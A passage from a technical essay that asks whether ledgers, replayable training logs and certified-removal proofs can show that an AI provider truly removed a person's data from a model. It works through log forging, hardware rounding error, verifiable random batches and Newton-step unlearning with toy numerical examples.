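The model also runs whether or not the provider logs anything. A browser can reject an unlogged certificate, but someone who asks a chatbot a question can't tell from the answer which model produced it or whether that model is in a log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of their statements, and advise people to reject any that lack a receipt from a log they trust. This advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to install software, but of little use to someone whose data is in a model that other people are using.

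The requester cannot recognise a false entry, because they know that they asked for deletion but not what the provider then did. By contrast, entries in the log for the USB Armory, a tiny computer, can be checked. According to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, each entry names a version of the source code, the tools for building it and the hash of the resulting program. Anyone can build the program again and compare hashes. The replay log in *Unlearning at Scale* would make a deletion entry checkable in much the same way, but only for someone with access to the training data, which usually means the provider.

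### The same-ledger argument

If the provider would have written the same ledger whether or not it changed the model, the ledger is not evidence either way about whether the model changed.

Write $U$ for "the provider unlearned the data" and $E$ for "the ledger contains an entry recording this". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\text{not } U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)}$$

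The last fraction compares how likely the entry is in each case. If a provider would log completion either way, the fraction is 1. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that the provider had unlearned the data should still think so after reading the entry. A stronger hash function or more witnesses would make no difference, because they only ensure that the entry is the one the provider wrote.

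The argument holds even if providers are honest. A program might write "completed" as soon as it queues an unlearning job, and the job might then crash or run on the wrong copy of the model. The ledger would look the same as if the job had succeeded.

A ledger can still be useful when providers can make false entries. Suppose providers always log unlearning they have done, and log it half the time when they have skipped it. An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that a provider had done the unlearning should raise that to 67% on seeing an entry. If providers log skipped unlearning 95% of the time, the auditor should raise it only to 51%. A missing entry is much more informative, because if providers always log completed unlearning, it means that this one has not done it. The ledger is therefore better at exposing providers that skip unlearning and log nothing than those that skip it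 and log a false entry.

Certificate logs avoid the problem because their contents depend on whether anyone has issued a certificate that browsers will accept, which is what the domain owner wants to know. Any such certificate should be in the logs.

Anyone who defends a deletion ledger as evidence of unlearning must explain why a provider that skipped the unlearning would be less likely to record an entry.

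### Model hashes, liability and proofs

One suggestion is to log a hash of the model after each deletion. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes extending a system for signing software and logging the signatures to cover models. This helps detect tampering with a model. As evidence of unlearning, the logged hashes might expose a provider that forgot to carry out a deletion, but a provider that wanted to deceive could change a single bit of one weight and log the new hash.

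A similar weakness appears in *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026), a draft standard for records meant to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It offers "Cryptographic proof that a human reviewed AI-generated text", which can exempt a publisher from labelling the text as AI-generated. The checks cover the record's format, its signature and its link to an earlier record. If the publisher reports a substantial edit, the hash of the text must also have changed, but adding a comma would change it. The checks would show that the publisher claimed a human had reviewed the text, and the draft treats this as proof that one did.

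A model hash is more useful when someone can match it to the model in use. Anyone can hash a model they have downloaded. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, secure hardware could sign a statement identifying the model it has loaded. An app could then refuse to send messages to a server unless the server's model was in a public log, much as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. This would help to show that the logged model is the one in service, but it would not show that the model has forgotten anything.

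*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, defines five levels of evidence for software that handles private data. A provider reaches the lowest level by publishing a program's hash in a public log. To reach each higher level in turn, it must let outsiders run the program, publish its source code, make the build repeatable, and supply a computer-checked mathematical proof about the design or the code. The draft still gives logs an important role, because an unauthorised program leaves a permanent record that researchers can investigate later. For a deletion, though, the hash alone gives them very little to investigate.

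Liability is a better reply to the same-ledger argument. If a false entry can lead to a fine, a provider that skipped the unlearning has a reason not to claim that it did the work. The strength of that reason depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose skipping the work saves €100,000 and a false entry carries a fine of €5 million. A provider that cares only about money would lie if it thought the chance of discovery was below 2%. The chance is fairly high for certificates, because the domain owner only has to read the log. For a deletion, discovery usually requires an inspector, a court order or an employee who talks. Giving a regulator the power to inspect the provider's systems would therefore deter false entries more than improving the ledger's cryptography would.

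Birkholz and colleagues leave liability outside their standard. They aim to make it impossible for issuers to deny what they signed. A court would need this, but it does not help anyone discover that a statement is false. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, acknowledges similar limits in signed receipts for AI decisions. On its own, such a receipt does not establish that the named model ran, when the issuer made the receipt, or that the decision was correct. It also can't show that the issuer left no decisions out, which would require comparison with a record that the issuer did not produce. Requesters who keep copies of their deletion requests have such a record, so they could catch omissions from a deletion ledger.

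The argument would not apply to a ledger that accepted only entries with valid proofs of unlearning. Birkholz and colleagues allow a log's operator to check a statement's contents before registering it, so the operator could reject any claim of completion that lacked a proof of the kind Eisenhofer and colleagues built. A provider that had not run the unlearning procedure could not then register a claim that it had.

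### Spread-out influence, duplicates and copies

Even a true entry covers only one record and one model. A training record's effect on a model has no serial number or expiry date. A certificate is a separate object that the authority can revoke by its serial number, and it expires even if nobody revokes it. Each of Fina's certificates was valid for one year, and Microsoft blocked them on its customers' computers within hours of hearing from Cloudflare.

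That effect also spreads as training continues. Suppose a model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it receives. It moves to 15 after receiving 30, then to 8.5 after receiving 2. If the provider is asked to delete the 30 and subtracts the 15 it added, the result is −6.5. A model that had received only the 2 would be at 1. The results differ because the 30 also changed the starting point for the next step, and therefore what the model learned from the 2. In a language model, a single record can slightly change billions of weights, and every later training step starts from the changed values. A ledger entry therefore cannot identify a separate part of the model as the requester's.

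Duplicates cause a different problem, because deleting one record leaves its copies in place. Eisenhofer and colleagues have the server attach a unique identifier to every data point, so that each deletion request refers to exactly one record. If users 5 and 7 both submitted 30 alongside the earlier values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean would be about 13.3. Deleting only user 5's record would correctly lower it to 10, whereas deleting both copies would lower it to 5. Similarly, a person's phone number may appear both in their own chats and in a friend's. The provider can truthfully record that it has removed the first person's chats while the model still outputs the number.

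The provider may also have made new training data from a chat, such as a summary or a set of practice questions. These have different hashes from the original, so a search for exact copies would miss them. To find them, the provider would need to have recorded where each one came from.

Copies of the model are even harder to deal with, because the provider's ledger entry describes only the provider's own model. Suppose a customer copies the model when it is at 10 and fine-tunes the copy by moving it halfway towards the customer's own number, 20, which gives 15. If the provider later retrains the original and gets 5, the customer's copy stays at 15, although fine-tuning the corrected model would have given 12.5.

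Distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's answers, hides the connection further. If a small model learns to answer 10 because the large one did, the 30 has affected it even though that number was never in its training data. An auditor could search all of that data without finding the deleted record.

A well-designed ledger could at least keep track of these descendants. The BlockFUL system applies unlearning to every model on its chain that descends from the affected one. SCITT could support something similar, because issuers can give related statements a shared identifier so that readers can find them all. In a deletion entry, the provider could then list every model derived from the original and mark each one as corrected, withdrawn or still in use. Such a list would be more informative than the single word "completed", but it would include only the copies the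 provider knew about and chose to register. If the provider had released the weights for download, it could not make anyone delete or update their copy.

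## Whether a training record can be true to the model and false about the data

Suppose that, besides requests and claims of completion, the provider logged every checkpoint (intermediate version of the model) and every batch of data used to get from one checkpoint to the next. An auditor could then replay any training step. If every step replayed correctly and no batch contained the requester's record, the auditor would naturally conclude that the provider had not trained the model on that record.

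The toy mean shows why this conclusion may be wrong. The numbers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 also average 10, so a model of 10 can't prove that 30 was absent. Logging the steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the average of each batch. A batch of 2, 4 and 30 has an average of 12, so it moves the model to 6. A batch of 10, 12 and 14 also has an average of 12, so it moves the model to 6 too. A provider that trained on 30 could therefore write 10, 12 and 14 in its ledger, and the replay would match exactly.

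Finding a substitute batch is easy when the model has a single weight. In a real model, the batch has to produce the right change in thousands or billions of weights at once. Researchers disagree about how often a provider could find such a batch, and about how closely a replay must match before an auditor should accept it.

### Training logs and forged batches

Jia and colleagues introduced logs of this kind, under the name proof of learning, so that developers could show that they had done the work of training a model. Thudi and colleagues describe how an auditor checks one. The auditor loads checkpoint $w_i$, applies the training step $g$ to the logged batch $x_i$, and measures the distance $d$ between the result and the next logged checkpoint. The step passes if

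$$d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences between computers. Each check starts from a logged checkpoint, so these differences don't build up from one step to the next.

Someone who stole a finished model would have to invent its whole training history to pass this check. A provider that ignored a deletion request already has a genuine history and needs to change only the steps that used the record it was asked to delete. If training went through the data ten times, there are ten such steps.

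Thudi and colleagues call such a change forging. A forged log keeps every checkpoint from the genuine log but replaces the batches from dataset $D$ with batches $\tilde{x}_i$ from another dataset $D'$, and every step still passes:

$$d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i$$

$D'$ forges $D$ if such replacements exist for every log that training on $D$ could produce. When someone requests deletion, $D'$ would be $D$ without that person's record. The provider could then present a valid log of training on $D'$ even though it had not changed the model's weights.

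### Why large batches make forging easier

Training usually averages the updates from all the records in a batch, and averages vary less than single values do. Let $\mu$ be the average update over all the data the batches come from, and let $\sigma^2$ measure how widely the updates from single records vary around it. For a batch $\hat{x}$ of $b$ independent records, the variation is only $\sigma^2/b$. A standard result, Chebyshev's inequality, then limits how often a batch's update lands far from $\mu$:

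$$\Pr\big(|g(w,\hat{x}) - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the updates from two batches are both within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so an auditor with a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$ would accept either batch in place of the other. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 10% of batches of 1,000 records produce updates more than $\varepsilon$ from $\mu$, and at most 0.1% of batches of 100,000 do.

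Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole logs. Suppose training on $D$ could produce $\alpha$ different logs of at most $m$ steps each, and $D'$ contains $n$ batches. The probability that $D'$ forges $D$ with a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$ is then at least

$$\big[(1-q)(1-q^{\,n})\big]^{m\alpha}, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest variation at any checkpoint. As the batches grow, $q$ approaches zero and the probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same source. A further theorem covers a provider that can choose its batch size and collect as much new data as it likes. For any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is then part of a larger one that entirely different data can forge.

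These results are less alarming for an auditor with a strict tolerance. By the same formula, a tolerance ten times smaller requires batches a hundred times larger for the same guarantee. In the example above, a tolerance of about one in a hundred million would require batches of about $10^{17}$ records. But the formula gives only a minimum probability, and hiding one record is easier than replacing a whole batch. In a batch of 1,000, one record has a weight of one thousandth in the average, and the provider can leave the other 999 unchanged.

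Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, a small image classifier trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replay error was about one in a million in one experiment and about one in 100,000 in another. Even when they took the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below one in 10,000.

### What follows for a permanent ledger

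Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's weights nor its training log can define unlearning, because the same checkpoints can fit a history that includes the record and one that doesn't. They also reject the idea of a log that nobody can change, because the provider could write a new log that forges the old one. They say that limiting a provider to one training run might help but would be hard to enforce.

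The objection is convincing for a log that first appears after a deletion request. It is weaker if the provider published a hash of each checkpoint and batch during the original training. A forged log contains the same checkpoints as the genuine one, so an auditor could see that the supposedly retrained model had passed through the same states as the old one. To avoid detection, the provider would have to log false batches from the start. It could do so for data it knew it shouldn't have, such as pirated books, but it can't know in advance which users will ask for deletion.

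A proof that the provider carried out every logged step would not rule out forging. The provider could run the steps on substitute batches, prove it, and arrive at almost the same weights as before. Picking batches to reproduce the old model is not exact unlearning, even if every calculation is correct, so the agreed procedure has to include the rule for choosing batches.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) cite forging as one reason to stop comparing models with retrained ones and instead guarantee something about their outputs, such as a limit on how often a model leaks private information. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it than one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. This makes sense for someone who is mainly worried about leaks, but it doesn't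 help someone who wants to know whether the company stopped using their data. Earlier research also suggests that forging is harder than Alkhatib and colleagues imply.

### The case for accepting no error

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dispute Thudi and colleagues' earlier finding that a provider can forge training steps. They give conditions that an auditor can quickly check on a particular checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of training records gives exactly the same update at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including those the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two groups disagree because Thudi and colleagues count a close match as a forgery, while Baluta and colleagues require an exact one.

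Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reports the results in more detail. All 25 checkpoints tested for LeNet-5 were unforgeable when the calculations used 26 bits of precision, as were 25 for a second image classifier and five for a third. In a talk about the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle lawsuits over whether a company had trained on somebody's copyrighted material.

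The argument for zero tolerance is that computers are deterministic. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, a replay with the original random seeds, software and hardware should give exactly the same numbers, so any difference suggests cheating. *Unlearning at Scale* supports this, since its replays gave exactly the right weights.

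Baluta and colleagues also found that tiny errors grow as training continues. In the thesis, differences of about $10^{-14}$ led to clearly different models after five passes through the data. An auditor could therefore replay a long stretch of training without returning to the logged checkpoints, so that a forger's small errors would become large. But the differences in the thesis came only from adding numbers in a different order, which can also happen in an honest replay. Long replays are therefore useful only if the auditor can reproduce the provider's arithmetic exactly.

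### How much error hardware really causes

The order of addition matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Software for training models often picks the fastest order for the processor it is running on, so the order can change from run to run.

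Suliman and colleagues measured the effect by training four models, ranging from 1,601 weights to 5.7 million, and replaying each logged step ten times. They used two types of graphics processor, the RTX 4090 and the Tesla V100. The table gives the approximate size of the largest honest errors for LeNet-5. In deterministic mode, the software always uses the same order on a given processor.

| Replay of an honest log | Largest error |
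|---|---|
| Same type of processor, normal mode | $10^{-8}$ |
| Different type of processor, normal mode | $10^{-7}$ |
| Same type of processor, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different type of processor, deterministic mode | $10^{-6}$ |
| Training in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit number format | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |

When every record in a batch had to be replaced, the known forging methods produced errors on the same logs that were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16. An informed auditor would easily notice errors of either size.

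Replacing one record gave less consistent results. The error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the largest honest error, except with bfloat16 and batches of 100, where it was sometimes no larger than an honest error. The size of the error depended mainly on how well the model already predicted the record. A record that the model predicts well hardly changes the weights, so swapping it for another such record makes little difference. Early in training, the model predicts most records badly and a good substitute is hard to find. The provider has to replace the record in every pass through the data, including the early ones, and a single bad match exposes the forgery.

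However, the auditor can find that bad match only by replaying the right step, and cannot tell from a forged log which steps used the deleted record. The auditor would need to replay every step, which takes about as much computation as training the model. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for large language models.

Their measurements also show why it is hard to choose a tolerance. Thudi and colleagues forged a log with an error of $10^{-6}$. That is about 100 times the error of an honest log checked on the same type of processor, but about the same as the error of one checked on a different type in deterministic mode. An auditor who accepts only $10^{-8}$ would catch the forgery, but would also reject an honest log from a provider with different hardware. Raising the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ to avoid this might let the forgery through.

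Suliman and colleagues therefore consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the auditor doesn't have the original hardware. They are right about an outside auditor working alone, but a deletion audit could require the provider to keep a suitable machine available. Another option is to make different machines produce the same results, which Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to do in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

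In theory, some forgeries could pass even with zero tolerance. Suliman and colleagues prove that for a standard, fully connected classifier, two different records never give exactly the same update when each is used alone. For larger batches, they prove that there can be infinitely many exact substitutes if the data can take any numerical value. Their condition for this holds for batches of 115 or more when the images are 28 by 28 pixels and the network's first layer has 100 neurons. But real pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the team's substitutes weren't guaranteed to meet this requirement. The researchers know of no efficient method for finding substitutes that do, and suspect that no such method exists.

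### How rare suitable substitutes are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data could stand in for a given record. They define the forging set as all the data points whose effect on the weights is within $\varepsilon$ of the record's effect. Under their assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

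Here $d$ is the number of values in a record, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record barely changes its effect on the model. If $d$ is 10 and $r$ is 2, the exponent is 4, so dividing the tolerance by 10 divides the limit on the volume by 10,000. Images have hundreds or thousands of values, so the volume could shrink much faster. Dixit and colleagues prove similar results for training in batches.

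The proof requires that the model's error change smoothly almost everywhere as the data change, and that the tolerance be small enough. It also requires that the data not be concentrated on a few values, because a set with small volume could then have a high probability. Under these conditions, a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute.

But a forger doesn't have to choose at random. Dixit and colleagues recognise this, but argue that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. This doesn't follow for substitutes very close to the original. A photo with one pixel slightly changed affects the model almost exactly as the original does and looks as normal. Such near-copies take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, so their existence is consistent with the theorem. Real datasets can also contain exact duplicates,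 which the assumption about spread-out data excludes.

### Where the two sides differ

The two sides can both be right because they make different assumptions about the auditor's tolerance and the provider's freedom.

| Work | Tolerance | Batch size | Substitute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues | Fixed, above zero | As large as the provider likes | New data from the same source, or the rest of the dataset |
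| Baluta and colleagues | Zero | Fixed | The same dataset |
| Suliman and colleagues | No more than the measured hardware error | 50 to 2,000 records in the tests | The rest of the dataset in the tests, any valid data in the theory |
| Dixit and colleagues | Shrinks towards zero | Fixed | Any possible data, but chosen at random |

Thudi and colleagues hold the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues hold the batch size fixed and let the tolerance shrink. Neither theorem gives a useful probability for a typical audit, where the batch size and tolerance are both fixed and the provider may search for substitutes.

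Thudi and colleagues want to show that a log cannot define unlearning in general, which takes only a single dataset that another can forge, while an auditor wants to know whether a particular log is genuine. The experiments suggest that an auditor using a strict tolerance and a full replay would usually catch the forgeries that researchers know how to make.

### Taking the choice of batches away from the provider

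A forger relies on choosing which records go into a batch. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose removing that choice. They point out that the protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues does not protect against forging when training uses random batches.

In their system, the provider commits to the dataset once and never changes it. Each record has a bit that is 1 if training should use the record and 0 if not. When someone asks to delete a record, the provider sets its bit to 0, retrains the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. The proof combines the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never become a 1 again.

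A verifiable random function then selects the batches. It turns an input and the provider's secret key into a number that looks random, along with a proof that anyone can check using the provider's public key. The number determines which record goes into the batch. With 256 records, one of them deleted, and batches of 10, a provider that could choose freely could search about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ possible batches. This method limits it to the 26 batches it draws in each pass through the data.

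Wang and colleagues do not prove that forging becomes practically impossible, because the remaining chance of forgery depends on the model, the data and the tolerance. A provider can also get around the method if it can try many keys or inputs and keep the ones that produce convenient batches. Wang and colleagues have the provider register its key, but everyone also needs to agree on the inputs before training starts.

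Random batches can't solve the problem of near-duplicates. If users 5 and 7 both submitted the value 30, user 7's record will still affect the model in the same way after user 5's is deleted. Ordinary training uses every remaining record once in each pass, so user 7's record will come up however the provider draws the batches. Two records can also have almost the same effect on the weights without looking alike.

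Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate check. For each record in a batch, the provider proves whether its effect on the weights is within a set distance $\xi$ of the deleted record's effect:

$$\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_m,y_m)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)\big\| \le \xi$$

The two terms are the gradients of record $m$ in the batch and of the deleted record $u$. A record's gradient determines how training on it would change the weights. The system flags any record whose gradient is within the allowed distance of $u$'s gradient.

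A flag doesn't prove cheating, and if user 7 honestly submitted 30, the provider is entitled to keep it. Wang and colleagues also consider deleting flagged records but leave the question open, warning that deletion could violate the rights of the people who supplied them and that somebody could abuse it to remove other people's data.

The distance $\xi$ is also hard to set. Late in training, the model predicts many records well and their gradients are all close to zero, so a fixed distance could flag a large part of the dataset. The provider also needs the deleted record to calculate its gradient and to prove that training ignored it, so it would have to keep a copy of the data it was asked to delete for as long as it produced these proofs.

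Wang and colleagues tested single training steps on very small models. For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, proving a step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds. The check for near-duplicates took another 0.62 seconds, and an auditor could verify a proof in 0.2 seconds. These times are weak evidence of how long the same work would take for a language model with billions of weights.

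### What the ledger must fix in advance

Because a provider could fabricate a whole log offline, as Li and colleagues concede, a replay counts as evidence that the provider did not use a record only if the ledger commits the provider to the following before training starts:

1. The dataset, with a commitment to each record and where it came from. Otherwise the provider can invent a near-copy when it needs one.
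2. The starting weights, generated from a public random seed. Otherwise the provider could start from a model that had already learned from the record, and log only the training that came afterwards.
3. The batch size, learning rate and other settings. Large batches help a forger, and a very low learning rate can make each step smaller than the tolerance, so that any batch would pass.
4. The rule for drawing batches, including the key and inputs for any random function.
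5. The hardware, software and number format, with a tolerance based on honest replays under the same conditions. If the auditor can use the same equipment in deterministic mode, the tolerance should be zero.

The provider also has to publish a hash of each checkpoint during training, in a log that outsiders keep copies of. When it retrains after a deletion, it has to log the new run the same way. The auditor can then replay the two runs and compare them.

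If the provider met all these conditions and the auditor replayed every step, a matching log would be strong evidence that the listed data produced the model. The auditor would still have to ask about duplicates and would need access to the data or a proof in its place.

A provider cannot make any of these commitments retrospectively. If it first produces a log after someone has asked for deletion, even a perfect replay of the training shows only that the listed data could have produced the model.

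## Whether running an unlearning procedure removes the data's influence

A provider that makes all those commitments in advance can prove that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure on the right model and data. But if the procedure is a single reverse training step, the toy model ends at 6 instead of 5 even though the proof is valid. Finding out whether a procedure removes a record's influence requires proving a theorem about it or testing it experimentally.

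### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set out what such a theorem should say. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the data, $x$ the record to remove and $M$ the removal procedure. The procedure achieves $\epsilon$-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

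$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in \mathcal{T}\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in \mathcal{T}\big)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the probability that training on everything and then removing $x$ gives a model in $\mathcal{T}$, and the denominator is the probability that training without $x$ does. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. A larger $\epsilon$ allows them to differ more.

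For an auditor, $\mathcal{T}$ could be the set of models that a given test flags as containing a trace of the record. A test with a 1% false positive rate flags 1% of models trained without the record. At $\epsilon = 1$, the same test can flag at most $e \times 1\%$, or about 2.7%, of models that have been through the removal procedure. This limit applies to every possible test.

The table gives the limit for other values of $\epsilon$. The last column shows how sure an observer could become that a model had once seen the record, if they began by thinking it equally likely that the model went through removal or never saw the record.

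| $\epsilon$ | Most often a test with a 1% false positive rate can report a trace | Most certain the observer can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

At $\epsilon = 5$ the certificate is almost worthless, although a provider could still truthfully advertise "certified removal".

Guo and colleagues also define a weaker version with a failure probability $\delta$:

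$$P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in \mathcal{T}\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in \mathcal{T}\big) + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Setting $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the 2.7% limit by only 0.01 percentage points.

Even $\epsilon = 1$ is only a little better than doing nothing for an ordinary document in a huge dataset. The limit is 2.7%, and in the OLMo experiment, a test with the same false positive rate caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once and never unlearned. The certificate is more useful to people with unusual records, because tests can detect those far more easily and the limit is the same.

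Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require unlearned models to have exactly the same distribution as models trained without the record, so $\epsilon$ must be zero. They reason that a forgotten record should contribute nothing. This is closer to what most people mean by deletion, but it rules out nearly every fast method, and a requester may reasonably prefer a small, proven limit on the record's influence now to full retraining next year.

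### Why one finished model cannot display the guarantee

Both probabilities in the definition describe what would happen over many runs with different random choices, so the single model that a provider releases does not have an $\epsilon$.

The toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose an unlearned model is at most a distance $\Delta$ from the retrained one. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, use a standard result on how much random noise the provider must add to each weight to hide that distance. The noise needs a standard deviation of at least

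$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

The reverse step left the model at 6, a distance of 1 from the right answer. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ comes to about 4.8. The provider adds the noise and publishes, say, 7.3. An auditor who sees 7.3 cannot tell whether the provider added noise to 6, as it should have, or to the original 10. (The noise has also made the model nearly useless, which is why researchers try to get $\Delta$ as small as possible first.)

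*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of how regulators might audit unlearning, accordingly describes $\epsilon$ as "not directly observable by the auditor". In the paper's model, a provider would want a large $\epsilon$ because it lowers the limit on the accuracy lost to unlearning. That limit is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ and to the square of the share of data deleted, so halving $\epsilon$ doubles it and deleting twice as much data quadruples it.

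A proof of execution can help, but it has to cover the noise. Otherwise the provider could draw the noise a thousand times and publish whichever result was closest to its old model. Each calculation would be correct, but the published model would no longer follow the distribution in the theorem. The provider also has to keep the noise secret, since anyone who knew it could subtract it and recover the 6. It would therefore need to commit to a secret random seed before the request arrives, and later prove in zero knowledge that it used that seed.

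### A method with a proof

Guo and colleagues proved that their method achieves certified removal for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the inputs. They require a convex error function, meaning one shaped like a bowl, and add a penalty on large weights so that the bowl has a single lowest point. Training finds that point. Removing a record moves it slightly, and the method estimates its new position.

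1. Before training, the provider draws a random vector $b$ and adds the term $b^\top w$ to the error, where $w$ is the model's weights. This tilts the bowl a little in a random direction.
2. When a request arrives, the provider works out how strongly the record pulls on the trained weights $w^*$. This pull is the gradient $\Delta_x$.
3. It calculates the curvature of the error on the remaining data, known as the Hessian, $H$.
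4. It updates the weights in a single step, called a Newton step:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta_x$$

For the mean, with half the squared distance as the error, the gradient for 30 is $10 - 30 = -20$. Each of the four remaining numbers adds 1 to the curvature, so $H$ is 4. The new model is $10 - 20/4 = 5$, which is exactly the mean of the four remaining numbers. Unlike the reverse training step, the Newton step uses the curvature to set its size.

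The result is exact because squared error forms a parabola. Guo and colleagues point out that models trained on squared error therefore need no noise, and $\epsilon$ is 0. Logistic regression has a slightly different error curve, so the Newton step lands near the new lowest point but not on it. The slope of the error there, called the gradient residual, measures how much is left to correct.

Even a tiny residual can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a dataset in which each record affects its own weight, which is exactly zero if the record is absent. An unlearning method that reduced the weight from 3 to 0.001 would produce a model very close to the retrained one, yet anyone who saw 0.001 would know that the record had been there. The method needs the random tilt so that an observer who does not know $b$ cannot tell whether a small slope comes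 from the deleted record or from the tilt.

### How deletions use up the allowance

The tilt can hide only a limited amount of error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in $b$, the residuals from all deletions together may add up to at most

$$\frac{\sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the allowance is about $0.23\sigma$. After each deletion, the provider adds an upper limit on the new residual to a running total. If the total would exceed the allowance, the provider has to retrain from scratch with a new random tilt. A larger $\sigma$ allows more deletions before retraining but makes the model less accurate.

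In the largest experiment, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on a million photographs of different scenes. Accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% let them remove more than 10,000 photographs before they had to retrain. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

These figures cover only the final layer. The rest of the system was a large network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The experiment treated those images as public data that nobody would ask to remove, so the certificate would not cover an Instagram user's request to remove one of them.

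Some records use up more of the allowance than others. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove because they had affected the model most. Removing records in batches can also use more of the allowance. In the worst case, the residual grows with the square of the number of records removed at once, so a batch of ten could use as much as 100 single deletions. The provider can reduce this by calculating a limit on the residual for the actual data, which in the experiments was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst case.

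Guo and colleagues note that a provider already meets the definition of certified removal if it trained with differential privacy, adding enough noise that no single record could change the model much. It then need not do anything when a request arrives, and a ledger entry such as "removal certified, model unchanged" could be true. However, $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of records removed. A model with $\epsilon = 0.1$ for one record has $\epsilon = 1$ for ten and $\epsilon = 10$ for a hundred, which guarantees almost nothing.

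A certificate for a single deletion is incomplete without the running total of deletions. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) uses the term deletion capacity for the number of deletions a method can support within a set tolerance. A provider could publish this number when it releases a model, and each deletion entry in its ledger could state how much capacity remained.

### What changes for deep networks

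The proof for linear models does not carry over to neural networks, whose training loss has many local minima. One record may have determined which minimum the model reached. A Newton step would probably keep the model near that minimum, while retraining without the record might have led to a different one. Guo and colleagues say that extending their proof would require showing that individual records do not change which minimum the model reaches.

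The theorem also requires training to reach the exact lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large network well before that. The curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, which can leave the Newton step undefined or pointing uphill. For a model with a billion weights, the full Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to compute and invert. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says that the earlier theory it cites assumes convexity, and that nobody has yet verified whether its own assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) leaves the non-convex case to future work.

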